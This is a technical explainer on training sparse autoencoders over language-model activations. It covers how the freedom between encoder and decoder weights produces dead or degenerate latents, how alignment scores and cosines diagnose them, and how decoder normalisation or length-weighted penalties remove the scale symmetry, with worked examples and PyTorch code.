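# Constraining encoder and decoder weights when training sparse autoencoders

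## What a sparse autoencoder learns and where its weights are left free

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to split that activity into parts people can understand. Each part, or latent, has two weight vectors. One detects a pattern in the larger network's activity, and the other writes the pattern back. Ordinary training barely restricts how the two vectors relate. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) attributes two persistent faults to that freedom: some latents never fire, and the set of latents differs from one training run to the next.

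A language model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each layer it computes a vector of numbers, called activations, for each token. This vector has 768 entries in Pythia 160M, a small open model, and 2,304 in Google's Gemma 2 2B. We call one such vector $x$ and its length $n$.

The individual entries of $x$, one per neuron, mostly don't have meanings of their own. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a single neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Directions in activation space are easier to interpret than neurons. From here on, a feature is a direction that stands for a concept. The inner product of $x$ with the direction measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding a multiple of the direction to $x$ pushes the model's behaviour towards the concept. The linear representation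 hypothesis is the idea that models store concepts this way. A recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), treats it as a useful approximation with known counterexamples.

A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model presumably needs to represent more concepts than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, models do this by letting feature directions overlap slightly. High-dimensional spaces contain a great many almost perpendicular directions, and the interference between them stays tolerable as long as few features are present at once. This condition is plausible for text because, as Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position*, a dataset may span a huge number of concepts while a single sentence contains very few. If the hypothesis is right, every activation vector is roughly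 a sum of a few directions from a large set. It is still a hypothesis, and Barez and colleagues note that neurons can respond to unrelated concepts without superposition, and that methods like SAEs can find interpretable directions even when there is no superposition.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE is an attempt to recover the stock of directions from activations alone, without labels. It has $m$ latents, with $m$ usually far larger than $n$. Latent $i$ has an encoder vector $e_i$, a decoder vector $d_i$ and a bias $b_i$, and the whole network is two lines:

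$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

$$\hat{x} = \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\, d_i + b^{dec}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The number $f_i(x)$ is the latent's activation, and the latent is active, or fires, when its activation is above zero. The reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is the sum of the decoder vectors, each multiplied by its latent's activation, plus one shared bias. In matrix form, the encoder vectors are the rows of an $m \times n$ matrix $W^{enc}$ and the decoder vectors are the columns of an $n \times m$ matrix $W^{dec}$. The full set of decoder vectors is called the dictionary.

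The standard training loss has two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The first term penalizes reconstruction error, and the second penalizes activation, with a weight $\lambda$ that the researcher has to tune.

The encoder uses its own weights to approximate activations that the dictionary already determines in principle. The right activations for a given $x$ are the coefficients in the sparsest combination of decoder vectors that adds up to $x$. Finding that combination exactly is NP-hard, and classical dictionary learning runs a new search for every input. An SAE replaces the search with one matrix multiplication and a ReLU. Bricken and colleagues saw an advantage in this beyond speed, since a stronger search might recover features that the language model itself cannot access. The drawback is that $e_i$ is only a linear test that works well enough on the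 training data.

### A forward pass by hand

Take two dimensions, three latents, all biases zero, and the input $x = (2.6, 0.8)$.

| Latent | Encoder vector | Decoder vector | $e_i \cdot x$ | Activation | Adds to $\hat{x}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −0.75) | (1, 0) | 2 | 2 | (2, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 1.25) | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 1 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| 3 | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | −2.6 | 0 | (0, 0) |

The last column sums to (2.6, 0.8), a perfect reconstruction from two active latents.

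Changing only the decoder vector of latent 1, from (1, 0) to (0, 1), leaves the activations at 2, 1 and 0, because they don't depend on the decoder vectors. Latent 1 still fires on exactly the same inputs, but it now adds the wrong vector, so the reconstruction becomes (0.6, 2.8), with a squared error of 8.

If we restore the decoder and change only latent 1's encoder vector, setting it to (1, 0) to match its decoder vector, the activation rises from 2 to 2.6. The second decoder vector points partly along the first, and latent 1's activation now includes that overlap, which the tilt in the original encoder vector cancelled. The error is clearer on the input (0.6, 0.8), which contains only the second direction. Latent 1 originally gives 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 on this input, but after the change it gives 0.6.

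The encoder and decoder vectors also differ in trained SAEs. In a comment published alongside Bricken and colleagues' paper, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda reports training an SAE on a one-layer language model and finding a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between each latent's encoder and decoder vectors, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. (Latents 1 and 2 above score 0.8.) Nanda's explanation is the same as in the toy example: the encoder vector has to avoid interference from similar features, while the decoder vector only has to match the feature itself.

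### Enforcing sparsity and measuring the result

Researchers would like to penalise the number of active latents, but that number changes only in jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and gradient descent can't use it. The loss above instead penalises the sum of activations, known as the L1 penalty, which has a usable gradient. As a side effect, this penalty makes activations too small, which is called shrinkage. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the perfect reconstruction in the table has a loss of 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. Lowering latent 1 from 2 to 1.9 introduces a squared error of 0.01 but cuts the penalty to 0.58, for a total of 0.59, so training moves towards the slightly less accurate reconstruction. The penalty can also be reduced without changing the reconstruction, by making an activation smaller and its decoder vector longer.

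TopK removes the penalty and instead fixes how many latents can be active. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024), from OpenAI, applied this older idea to language models. The encoder computes $e_i \cdot x + b_i$ for every latent, keeps the $k$ largest values, and sets the rest to zero. The autoencoder is then trained on reconstruction error. This lets the researcher choose the sparsity directly instead of searching for a $\lambda$ that produces it. But because a latent's activation depends on the values of the other latents, computing it requires the whole encoder matrix, whereas with ReLU $e_i$ and $b_i$ are enough.

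A fixed $k$ is also wasteful when some inputs are more complicated than others. Suppose the toy SAE meets a second input, (−0.5, 0), on which only latent 3 fires, at 0.5. TopK with $k = 1$ keeps one latent for each input, so the first reconstruction is (2, 0), with a squared error of 1, and the second is perfect. BatchTopK (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024, *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*) instead keeps the $Bk$ largest activations across a batch of $B$ inputs. In this example it keeps 2 and 1, both from the first input. The first reconstruction is then perfect and the second has a squared error of 0.25, so the total error falls from 1 to 0.25 at the same average sparsity.

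Bussmann and colleagues saw the same thing at scale. Their SAE used a single latent on some tokens and more than 80 on others. With an average of 32 latents per token, it reconstructed activations from GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B better than TopK did. After training, they switch to a fixed threshold so that a latent's activation doesn't depend on the rest of the batch. They set the threshold to the smallest surviving activation, averaged over a number of batches, and zero everything below it.

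L0 is the average number of latents active on one input. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Alibaba's Qwen3 models with dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents and L0 targets of 80 and 160. At these settings, roughly 0.1% to 1% of the latents fire on a given token.

Explained variance measures the quality of the reconstruction:

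$$1 - \frac{\text{mean of } \|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\text{mean of } \|x - \mu\|^2}$$

where $\mu$ is the average activation vector. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than answering $\mu$ every time. It treats all errors of the same size alike, whether or not they matter to the language model. He and colleagues found that raising L0 barely moved explained variance, yet it generally improved the model's text prediction when they fed it reconstructions in place of the real activations.

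A dead latent is one that never activates on the evaluation data. Death tends to be permanent in a ReLU SAE. If $e_i \cdot x + b_i$ is negative on every input, the activation is always zero, and neither the encoder vector nor the decoder vector receives a gradient from the loss. Gao and colleagues found up to 90% of latents dead when they took no countermeasures, and cite an earlier SAE in which only 12 million of 34 million latents were alive. With countermeasures, they reduced the share of dead latents to 7% in an SAE with 16 million latents. Percentages from different papers may not be directly comparable because the criterion varies. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it hasn't activated for 10 million tokens, while Barez and colleagues suggest a cut-off at an activation rate of around 0.01%, which would also include latents that activate occasionally.

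### Detection uses one vector, steering the other

People use trained latents mainly for detection and steering. Detection means using a latent's activation to tell whether a concept is present, and steering means changing the model's activations to move its output towards the concept. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for both tasks, computes the detection score from $e_i$ and $b_i$ alone, and steers by adding a multiple of $d_i$ to $x$.

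Some researchers steer by clamping instead, and the decoder vector still supplies the direction. The procedure in Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), *Steering LLMs?*, is to record the reconstruction error $x - \hat{x}$, set latent $i$ to a chosen value $\alpha$, decode, and add the recorded error back. Most of the terms cancel, and what remains is

$$x + (\alpha - f_i(x))\, d_i$$

The encoder affects the size of the push and nothing else.

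This matters because a latent's label describes what $e_i$ picks out, but steering uses $d_i$ under the same label. A person, or more often a language model, writes the label after looking at the texts on which the latent fires most strongly. The label often fits both $e_i$ and $d_i$. For example, Bricken and colleagues studied a latent for Arabic script. Such text made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fired, and activating the latent made Arabic-script tokens more likely in the output.

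Results in AxBench suggest that a latent's encoder and decoder vectors do not automatically agree. Wu and colleagues first chose latents by their published labels, then chose for each concept the latent that best separated labelled examples. Detection improved from 0.695 to 0.917, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Steering went from 0.165 to 0.157 on a scale of 0 to 2, so better detectors did not make better steering vectors. Prompting the model scored 0.894 on the same steering scale. Jørgensen and Hansen later got SAE steering close to LoRA, a light form of finetuning, though short of prompting. Their selection procedure matches latents to labelled texts and screens them for their effect on the model's output, so it checks both the encoder and decoder vectors.

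### What the loss leaves open

Each latent has $n$ encoder weights, $n$ decoder weights and one bias, or $2n + 1$ free parameters. This is 1,537 per latent for Pythia 160M and 4,609 for Gemma 2 2B. A dictionary of 16,384 latents on Pythia has about 25 million parameters. The loss depends on these parameters only through the reconstruction and the activations, so it has no term that compares $e_i$ with $d_i$, or one latent with another. This leaves the weights free in three ways.

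- **Length:** multiplying a ReLU latent's encoder vector and bias by a positive number and dividing its decoder vector by the same number leaves the reconstruction unchanged.
- **Direction of the encoder relative to the decoder:** the two vectors of a latent can sit at any angle, even perpendicular, and their inner product (the alignment score) can take any value.
- **Overlap between latents:** two latents can have nearly the same decoder vector and share one feature between them, and the sum still comes out right.

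## Finding degenerate latents in a trained sparse autoencoder

Researchers call this freedom in the weights degeneracy, and it can leave an SAE with redundant or meaningless latents. Part of it is visible in the weights alone, because anyone who has the SAE can check how each latent's two vectors relate. The alignment score of latent $i$ is their inner product, which equals their lengths times the cosine of the angle between them:

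$$a_i = e_i \cdot d_i = \|e_i\|\,\|d_i\|\cos\theta_i$$

In the toy example above, all three latents have an alignment score of exactly 1, and their cosines are 0.8, 0.8 and 1. Changing latent 1's decoder vector to (0, 1), which ruined the reconstruction, lowers its score to −0.75 and its cosine to −0.6, so both measures detect the fault. Neither detects the fault in the other change, which set latent 1's encoder vector to (1, 0). The score stays at 1 and the cosine rises to 1, even though the latent now fires on an input that contains only its neighbour's direction.

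### What the alignment score measures

Suppose latent $i$ is active on an input $x$, and we add $t\,d_i$ to that input. The latent's activation rises by $t\,a_i$, so its contribution to the reconstruction grows by $t\,a_i\,d_i$. The alignment score $a_i$ is therefore the fraction of the added $d_i$ that the latent reconstructs. At 1 the latent reconstructs everything we added, and at 0.5 it reconstructs half, so other latents must account for the rest. At 0 its activation doesn't change, and below 0 its activation falls as we add more of $d_i$.

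Brzozowski and Chung derive the value 1 from an SAE with a single latent, no biases and no sparsity penalty. Perfect reconstruction requires $x = \alpha d$ for some activation $\alpha$. The encoder must produce the same $\alpha$, so $e \cdot \alpha d = \alpha$, and the alignment score $a = e \cdot d$ must be 1. If the latent has an encoder bias $b$, the condition becomes $\alpha a + b = \alpha$, or $a = 1 - b/\alpha$. A latent with a bias of −0.5 that typically fires at 2 then needs a score of 1.25, so scores somewhat above 1 are not a concern.

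The inner product of a latent's encoder and decoder vectors (its alignment score) and their cosine both stay the same when one vector is lengthened and the other shortened to match. Brzozowski and Chung prefer the inner product because of this scale symmetry, but the symmetry doesn't favor either measure. The two differ when only one vector changes length. If we shrink an encoder vector to a tenth of its length, the cosine doesn't change, but the alignment score falls to a tenth, which is right because the latent now recovers a tenth as much of its own direction. The alignment score therefore reflects whether the latent responds with the right strength as well as whether the two vectors point the same way, while the cosine measures only the latter. Both take little compute, so it makes sense to compute both.

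### Computing and plotting the scores

With the two weight matrices as `W_enc` and `W_dec`, the calculation in PyTorch is:

```python
a = (W_enc * W_dec.T).sum(dim=1)
cos = a / (W_enc.norm(dim=1) * W_dec.norm(dim=0))
```

This check takes one multiplication per encoder weight, about 151 million for a dictionary of 65,536 latents on Gemma 2 2B, and needs no text or forward passes. A latent whose encoder or decoder vector has shrunk to zero length has no cosine, so such latents must be counted separately. There can be many of them. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) added a penalty on the squared weights (L2 regularisation) to a TopK SAE, and most of its latents collapsed to zero length during training.

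The next step is to plot a histogram of each measure. The cosine between two random directions in $n$ dimensions has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.036 for Pythia 160M and 0.021 for Gemma 2 2B. If the cosine histogram has a peak at zero about that wide, the latents in that peak have encoder and decoder vectors that are no more related than random ones.

Brzozowski and Chung plotted alignment scores for pretrained SAEs on Pythia 70M, the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B, and Gemma 2 2B. All three histograms have two peaks, with many latents well aligned and a substantial group scoring near zero. They conjecture that latents with scores near or below zero are uninterpretable artifacts of training.

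### Do low scores pick out bad latents?

To test the conjecture, Brzozowski and Chung compared alignment scores with two existing measures of latent quality. One is maximal cosine similarity (MCS). To compute it, a researcher trains a second SAE on the same activations, usually with a larger dictionary, and finds the highest cosine similarity between a latent's decoder vector and any decoder vector in the second dictionary. An MCS near 1 means the second SAE learned nearly the same direction. Training the second SAE takes a lot of compute, and the alignment score doesn't require it.

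MCS also tends to have two peaks. Huben (2023), in *Sparse autoencoder features are bimodal*, studied SAEs on a tiny transformer with 128 neurons in the layer of interest. MCS for a dictionary of 1,024 latents, scored against one of 8,192, peaked near 1 and near 0.3. Huben got nearly the same distribution below 0.5 from random vectors, so the lower peak is not evidence of partial agreement. In 128 dimensions, the closest of 8,192 random directions to a given vector typically has a cosine of about 0.3 with it. Larger dictionaries had more latents in the upper peak, but the share of latents there fell from over 90% with 256 latents to under 25% with 4,096.

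In an SAE trained on activations from layer 2 of a Pythia model, the correlation between alignment score and MCS was 0.65. Latents with low alignment were consistently absent from the larger dictionary. Alignment score had a weaker correlation, 0.32, with automated interpretability scores, which measure how well a latent's machine-written label predicts its activations.

A correlation of 0.65 with MCS means that a linear fit on the alignment scores accounts for 42% of the variance in MCS. For interpretability, the correlation of 0.32 means 10%. If the scores were jointly normal, which they aren't, then of two latents picked at random, the one with the higher alignment score would also have the higher MCS about 73% of the time and the higher interpretability score about 60% of the time. These correlations are strong enough to help decide which latents to inspect first, but too weak to justify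 deleting a latent without inspecting it.

The two-peaked shape can also produce a correlation of 0.65 when one group of latents is low on both measures and another is high on both, even if the measures are unrelated within each group. So the result supports treating a latent at 0 differently from a latent at 1, but it gives little reason to prefer 0.9 to 0.7. Neither correlation can show that misalignment causes a latent to be bad, since a latent that never became useful might end up misaligned as a result.

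These measures can also be misleading. Huben listed three possible explanations for low-MCS latents, one of which was that they are meaningful but the larger dictionary missed them. This does happen. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that latents with no counterpart in a second run can still have high-scoring explanations. Interpretability scores can also be too high. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, report a score of 0.87 for SAEs with some weights fixed at or held near random values, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs.

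### Latents that never found a direction

The lower peak would include the latents that Anthropic's interpretability team calls the ultralow density cluster. These latents fire very rarely and have no obvious meaning, yet they made up most of the dictionary in the team's very wide SAEs. When Neel Nanda replicated the work, the encoder vectors in this cluster all pointed in nearly the same direction, which was consistent across random seeds, but the decoder vectors looked random.

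Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) hypothesize that these latents never learned a useful decoder direction. When such a latent fires, it adds a useless vector to the reconstruction and incurs the L1 penalty, so the gradient pushes its activation down. This drives most of its encoder weights towards zero. The updates warn readers to treat this explanation like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting.

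The surviving weights are on neurons that are weakly active across the whole dataset. Anthropic's SAEs subtracted the decoder bias from the input before encoding, so each of these neurons' input to the encoder was roughly the same nonzero number on every token. If that number is 0.3, a weight of −2 contributes −0.6 every time, which has the same effect as lowering the latent's bias by 0.6. Every update that makes such latents fire less therefore moves these weights in the same direction in all of them, and their encoder vectors end up parallel.

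A random decoder vector is almost perpendicular to any fixed direction in a high-dimensional space, so these latents should have cosines close to zero. If the encoder vectors in the low-cosine cluster all point the same way, Anthropic's account probably applies, and these are failed latents that training was still pushing to stop activating.

### The histogram depends on the training recipe

Other failed latents have a high cosine similarity between their encoder and decoder vectors. Many SAEs use tied initialisation, which starts the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and then lets the two diverge during training. A latent that dies early stops receiving gradients from the reconstruction loss, so its two vectors stay near their initial values, which point in the same direction.

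Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, found this in GPT-2 Small. Their SAE adds a learned vector for each token to the reconstruction, and they initialized its encoder parallel to its decoder. The histogram of encoder-decoder cosines had a peak at 0.9, which corresponded to latents whose activations never rose above 3. Nearly all of these latents had a cosine below 0.2 with every latent in a public SAE for the same model, and the texts they fired on were often hard to interpret. Dooms and Wilhelm use a high encoder-decoder cosine as a test for dead latents, which is the opposite of the rule that Brzozowski and Chung's histograms suggest.

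Jedryszek and Crook count a latent as alive only if its cosine exceeds 0.1. They trained TopK SAEs with tied initialisation on layer 3 of Pythia 70M, the same layer as in Brzozowski and Chung's Pythia histogram. Without a weight penalty, all 16,384 latents in one SAE passed the test, so there was no cluster near zero. With an L2 penalty, only 1,699 passed. The penalty split the TopK latents into two groups, but it only shifted the BatchTopK latents towards lower cosines, without creating a second peak. At least for the cosine, these results contradict Brzozowski and Chung's claim that two peaks appear across all modern SAE architectures.

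### A lower cosine can be useful

The toy example already contained a reason for $e_i$ and $d_i$ to differ. Take two decoder vectors of length 1 with a cosine of $c$ between them, and look for an encoder vector that responds with 1 to the first and 0 to the second. The shortest solution is

$$e_1 = \frac{d_1 - c\,d_2}{1 - c^2}$$

For $d_1 = (1, 0)$ and $d_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$, this gives (1, −0.75), the encoder vector of latent 1. Its alignment score is 1 whatever the overlap $c$, but its cosine with $d_1$ is $\sqrt{1 - c^2}$, which is 0.8 for an overlap of 0.6 and 0.5 for an overlap of 0.87. If a latent has several overlapping neighbours, its encoder vector has to be orthogonal to all of their directions, which can lower the cosine further.

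On this reading, a moderate cosine between a latent's encoder and decoder vectors results from reducing interference, which is necessary for good detection in a crowded dictionary. O'Neill and colleagues (2024) give some evidence for this in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained TopK SAEs on embeddings (vectors that summarise whole texts) of scientific abstracts. In an SAE with 9,216 latents trained on computer science papers, the mean cosine between encoder and decoder vectors was 0.57. Dead latents can't explain this figure, because none remained at the end of training. The initialisation can't explain it either, because the encoder vectors started parallel to the decoder vectors and diverged during training.

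If interference is the cause, latents with close neighbours should have lower encoder–decoder cosines. O'Neill and colleagues compared each latent's cosine with its highest similarity to any other latent and found a slight negative correlation, meaning that more isolated latents tended to be better aligned. This fits the prediction, but the correlation is weak enough that other causes may also contribute.

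The two readings agree more than they first appear to. When an encoder vector tilts to avoid interference, its cosine with the decoder vector falls, but the alignment score can stay at 1 because the encoder vector also gets longer. A latent that never learned a direction has both measures near zero. The alignment score therefore doesn't flag a latent with a cosine of 0.5 and a score of 1 as degenerate, which is a better argument for using it than scale symmetry is.

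### When scores near zero are normal

A score near zero isn't always a fault either. Suppose an SAE had no ReLU or TopK step, so that every latent contributed to every input, and suppose it reconstructed every possible input perfectly. Ignoring biases, $W^{dec}W^{enc}$ would then be the $n \times n$ identity matrix, whose diagonal entries sum to $n$. Swapping the order of two matrices doesn't change the sum of the diagonal of their product, and the diagonal of $W^{enc}W^{dec}$ holds the alignment scores. So

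$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} a_i = \frac{n}{m}$$

For Gemma 2 2B, with $n = 2{,}304$ and a dictionary of 65,536 latents, perfect reconstruction would give a mean of 0.035 across latents, almost exactly where Brzozowski and Chung expect to find artifacts.

Gating raises the alignment scores in a small example with two dimensions and four latents, whose decoder vectors are (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Without gating, the encoder vectors can be half the decoder vectors. The input (2.6, 0.8) then gives activations of 1.3, −1.3, 0.4 and −0.4, which reconstruct it perfectly, and every alignment score is 0.5, or 2/4. With a ReLU, the two negative activations become zero. The other two latents must reconstruct the input alone, so the encoder vectors must double in length and the scores rise to 1.

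Real SAEs have gating, so $n/m$ does not predict their scores. The calculation shows that a score of 1 is a sensible target because few latents are active at once, so it is a less sensible target for latents that fire on a large share of tokens. Sparse latents can also reconstruct well without scoring 1. If two perpendicular features always appear together at equal strength, one latent can detect the first and write the second while another detects the second and writes the first, which gives a perfect reconstruction even though both latents score 0.

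### Inspecting the clusters

The histograms only identify candidates. To find out what they are, we need each latent's firing rate on a large sample of text, along with the texts on which it fires most strongly. The combination of score and cosine suggests where to start:

| Alignment score | Cosine | Possible cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | Near 0 | No useful decoder direction found | Whether the encoder vectors in the cluster are parallel |
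| Near 1 | Around 0.5 | Interference avoidance | Whether the latent has close neighbours in the dictionary |
| Well below 1 | Near 1 | Encoder vector too short, or latent stuck at a scaled-down tied start | Firing rate and largest activation |
| Near 1 | Near 1 | Isolated feature, or latent stuck at a tied start | Firing rate and largest activation |

If the starting weights are available, comparing them with the trained weights shows whether a latent is stuck. If a latent has barely moved since initialisation, its alignment comes from the initialisation.

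Another useful test is to remove the low-cosine cluster and measure how much the reconstruction error increases. Jedryszek and Crook ran a similar test on SAEs with 1,568 latents trained on images of handwritten digits. In the version with an L2 penalty, the 250 latents with the highest cosines accounted for most of the reconstruction. This test gives more direct evidence than a correlation with interpretability scores, although removing a latent can have little effect on the total error even if it captures a rare concept.

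Passing a cosine threshold does not guarantee that a latent is interpretable. Jedryszek and Crook sampled 300 of the 1,699 latents that passed their threshold in the penalised Pythia SAE, and their automated procedure failed to produce a valid explanation for 115 of the 300.

A histogram also counts every latent once, however much the SAE uses it. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) found that in SAEs with 4,000 to 128,000 latents, the ten most frequently firing latents typically supplied 7.8% of the total activation on an input. They also found that the latents with the largest shares of activation were less interpretable and more redundant than the rest. A random sample from either peak will almost always miss these latents, so they should be inspected separately, whatever their alignment scores.

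## Fixing the length of the encoder and decoder vectors

Length is the easiest of these freedoms to remove. Take a latent with encoder vector $e$, bias $b$ and decoder vector $d$. Multiply $e$ and $b$ by a positive number $c$, and divide $d$ by $c$. Since $\mathrm{ReLU}(cz) = c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ whenever $c$ is positive, the latent's contribution to the reconstruction is

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(c\,e \cdot x + c\,b)\,\frac{d}{c} = c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(e \cdot x + b)\,\frac{d}{c} = \mathrm{ReLU}(e \cdot x + b)\,d$$

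This holds for every input, so the latent fires on the same inputs as before and adds the same vector. Each latent can have its own $c$, so a dictionary of 16,384 latents has 16,384 of these scale symmetries.

The L1 penalty doesn't share the symmetry, because it depends on the activations and ignores the decoder vectors. Here is the toy SAE again, with the input (2.6, 0.8) and $\lambda = 0.2$, after rescaling every latent by the same $c$:

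| $c$ | Activations | Decoder vectors | Reconstruction | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 and 1 | (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) | (2.6, 0.8) | 0.6 |
| 1/2 | 1 and 0.5 | (2, 0) and (1.2, 1.6) | (2.6, 0.8) | 0.3 |
| 1/100 | 0.02 and 0.01 | (100, 0) and (60, 80) | (2.6, 0.8) | 0.006 |

Every row has two active latents, so the code is equally sparse in all of them. Training can keep lowering the loss just by lengthening the decoder vectors.

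The penalty also stops discouraging codes that aren't sparse. Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?*, start from the coefficients that reconstruct an input best, most of which are generally far from zero. Scaling all of them down and the decoder up by the same factor makes the penalty as small as we like without changing the reconstruction error. The argument works for any smooth penalty with its minimum at zero, so replacing L1 with another such function doesn't help.

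TopK has no sparsity penalty that rescaling could lower, and rescaling a single latent isn't a symmetry because it can change which latents are kept. With $k = 1$, the toy SAE keeps latent 1, because its value of 2 is larger than latent 2's value of 1, and the squared error is 1. If we rescale latent 1 with $c = 0.4$, its value drops to 0.8 and TopK keeps latent 2 instead. The reconstruction becomes (0.6, 0.8), with a squared error of 4. Rescaling all latents by the same $c$ is still a symmetry because it preserves their ranking.

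### Unit-length decoder vectors

The usual way to keep rescaling from lowering the L1 penalty is to hold every decoder vector at length 1. This doesn't limit what the SAE can compute, because any latent with a nonzero decoder vector $d$ can be rescaled with $c = \|d\|$ so that its decoder vector has length 1 and its contribution to the reconstruction stays the same. The activation then equals the length of the vector that the latent adds to the reconstruction, so the penalty depends on a quantity that rescaling can't change.

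Bricken and colleagues first implemented this by resetting each decoder vector to length 1 after every update. They then found that removing part of the gradient before the update gave a small but real reduction in the loss. Each training step becomes:

1. Compute the gradient $g$ of the loss with respect to $d$.
2. Subtract the part of $g$ parallel to $d$, leaving $g - (g \cdot d)\,d$.
3. Give the result to the optimiser and update $d$.
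4. Divide $d$ by its length.

With plain gradient descent, step 2 is nearly redundant, because the parallel part of the gradient only changes the length of $d$, which step 4 resets. Step 2 matters more with Adam, the optimiser that most SAE researchers use. Adam keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and another of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second to set the size of the update. On the first update this ratio is 1 or −1, so every weight moves by exactly the learning rate, whatever the size of its gradient.

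Suppose $d = (0.6, 0.8)$ and the downhill direction (minus the gradient) is (5.2, 8.6), which equals $10d$ plus (−0.8, 0.6). The $10d$ only lengthens the vector, so the useful part is (−0.8, 0.6), which lowers the first entry and raises the second. But both entries of (5.2, 8.6) are positive, so Adam with a learning rate of 0.01 raises both, moving $d$ to (0.61, 0.81). Renormalising gives about (0.602, 0.799), so the vector has turned the wrong way. If we remove the parallel part first, Adam moves $d$ to (0.59, 0.81), and renormalising gives about (0.589, 0.808), which is a turn in the right direction.

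The damage also lasts beyond one step, because Adam's running averages retain the part of the gradient parallel to $d$. When that part is large, it raises the average of squared gradients, which makes later steps smaller, including the useful ones. An L1 penalty makes large parallel parts likely, because it shrinks the activations and leaves reconstructions too short along $d$, so the gradient keeps pushing $d$ to lengthen.

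In PyTorch, with the decoder vectors as columns of `W_dec`:

```python
loss.backward()
with torch.no_grad():
    parallel = (W_dec.grad * W_dec).sum(dim=0)
    W_dec.grad -= parallel * W_dec
optimizer.step()
with torch.no_grad():
    W_dec /= W_dec.norm(dim=0)
```

The final line is still necessary, because Adam's step usually has a small parallel part even when the gradient has none.

A looser constraint caps the length at 1. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, mention this as a way to tell productive directions from unproductive ones. They expected no systematic effect on performance and kept the exact constraint for simplicity. The cap could plausibly separate the directions because a useful latent reduces its penalty by having the longest decoder vector allowed, while a useless one gains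 nothing from reaching the cap.

With the decoder length fixed, the encoder length sets how strongly a latent fires. When Bricken and colleagues restarted a dead latent during training, they pointed both its vectors at an input that the SAE reconstructed badly, gave the decoder vector length 1, and gave the encoder vector a fifth of the average encoder length among live latents. The restarted latent then fired only weakly, which limited its interference with the rest of the dictionary. They also reset Adam's running averages for those weights.

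### Weighting the penalty by decoder length

In April 2024, Anthropic dropped the constraint on decoder length and changed the penalty to

$$\lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|$$

Rescaling a latent turns $f_i$ into $c f_i$ and $\|d_i\|$ into $\|d_i\|/c$, so their product stays the same. In the table above, the weighted penalty is 0.6 in every row. Longer decoder vectors don't lower this penalty, so training needs neither the projection nor the renormalisation.

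Anthropic converts the finished SAE to unit-length decoder vectors with

$$e_i' = \|d_i\|\,e_i, \qquad b_i' = \|d_i\|\,b_i, \qquad d_i' = \frac{d_i}{\|d_i\|}$$

These formulas are the scale symmetry with $c = \|d_i\|$, so the converted SAE gives the same reconstructions. Its ordinary L1 penalty equals the weighted penalty of the original. The original and converted SAEs therefore have the same loss under their respective methods, and the methods can differ only in how training reaches a solution.

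That difference may still matter. Anthropic considered the new penalty the most important change since Bricken and colleagues' work. The older recipe often produced many dead or nearly identical latents in large dictionaries, whereas the new one left fewer than 1% dead without any restarts. But Anthropic also made other changes, including a new initialisation, a new learning rate schedule and a gradual increase in $\lambda$ over the first 5% of training. It didn't test every change separately, so the penalty may not be the only cause of the drop in dead latents. It also chose the changes by their effect on the loss, which it acknowledged wasn't what it ultimately cared about.

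With the weighted penalty, rescaling a latent's encoder and decoder vectors no longer lowers the loss, but decoder vectors can still differ in length. Two latents that contribute equally to the reconstruction can therefore have very different raw activations, and adding $3d_i$ to the model's activations changes them more when $d_i$ is longer. It's best to convert the SAE to unit-length decoder vectors before comparing activations or choosing steering strengths.

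Other penalties can use the same weighting. In January 2025, Anthropic described a recipe that uses the penalty $\lambda \sum_i \tanh(4 f_i(x)\|d_i\|)$, which levels off near $\lambda$ for each strongly active latent and so comes closer to counting active latents. Without $\|d_i\|$, rescaling could shrink this penalty too. A latent with an activation of 2 would add about $\lambda$ to the penalty, and rescaling it with $c = 1/100$ would reduce that contribution to about $0.08\lambda$.

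Lu and colleagues instead penalise the squared decoder weights, which adds a second coefficient to tune.

### Unit-length encoder vectors

Everything so far concerns the decoder. The encoder computes

$$e_i \cdot x = \|e_i\|\,\|x\|\cos(e_i, x)$$

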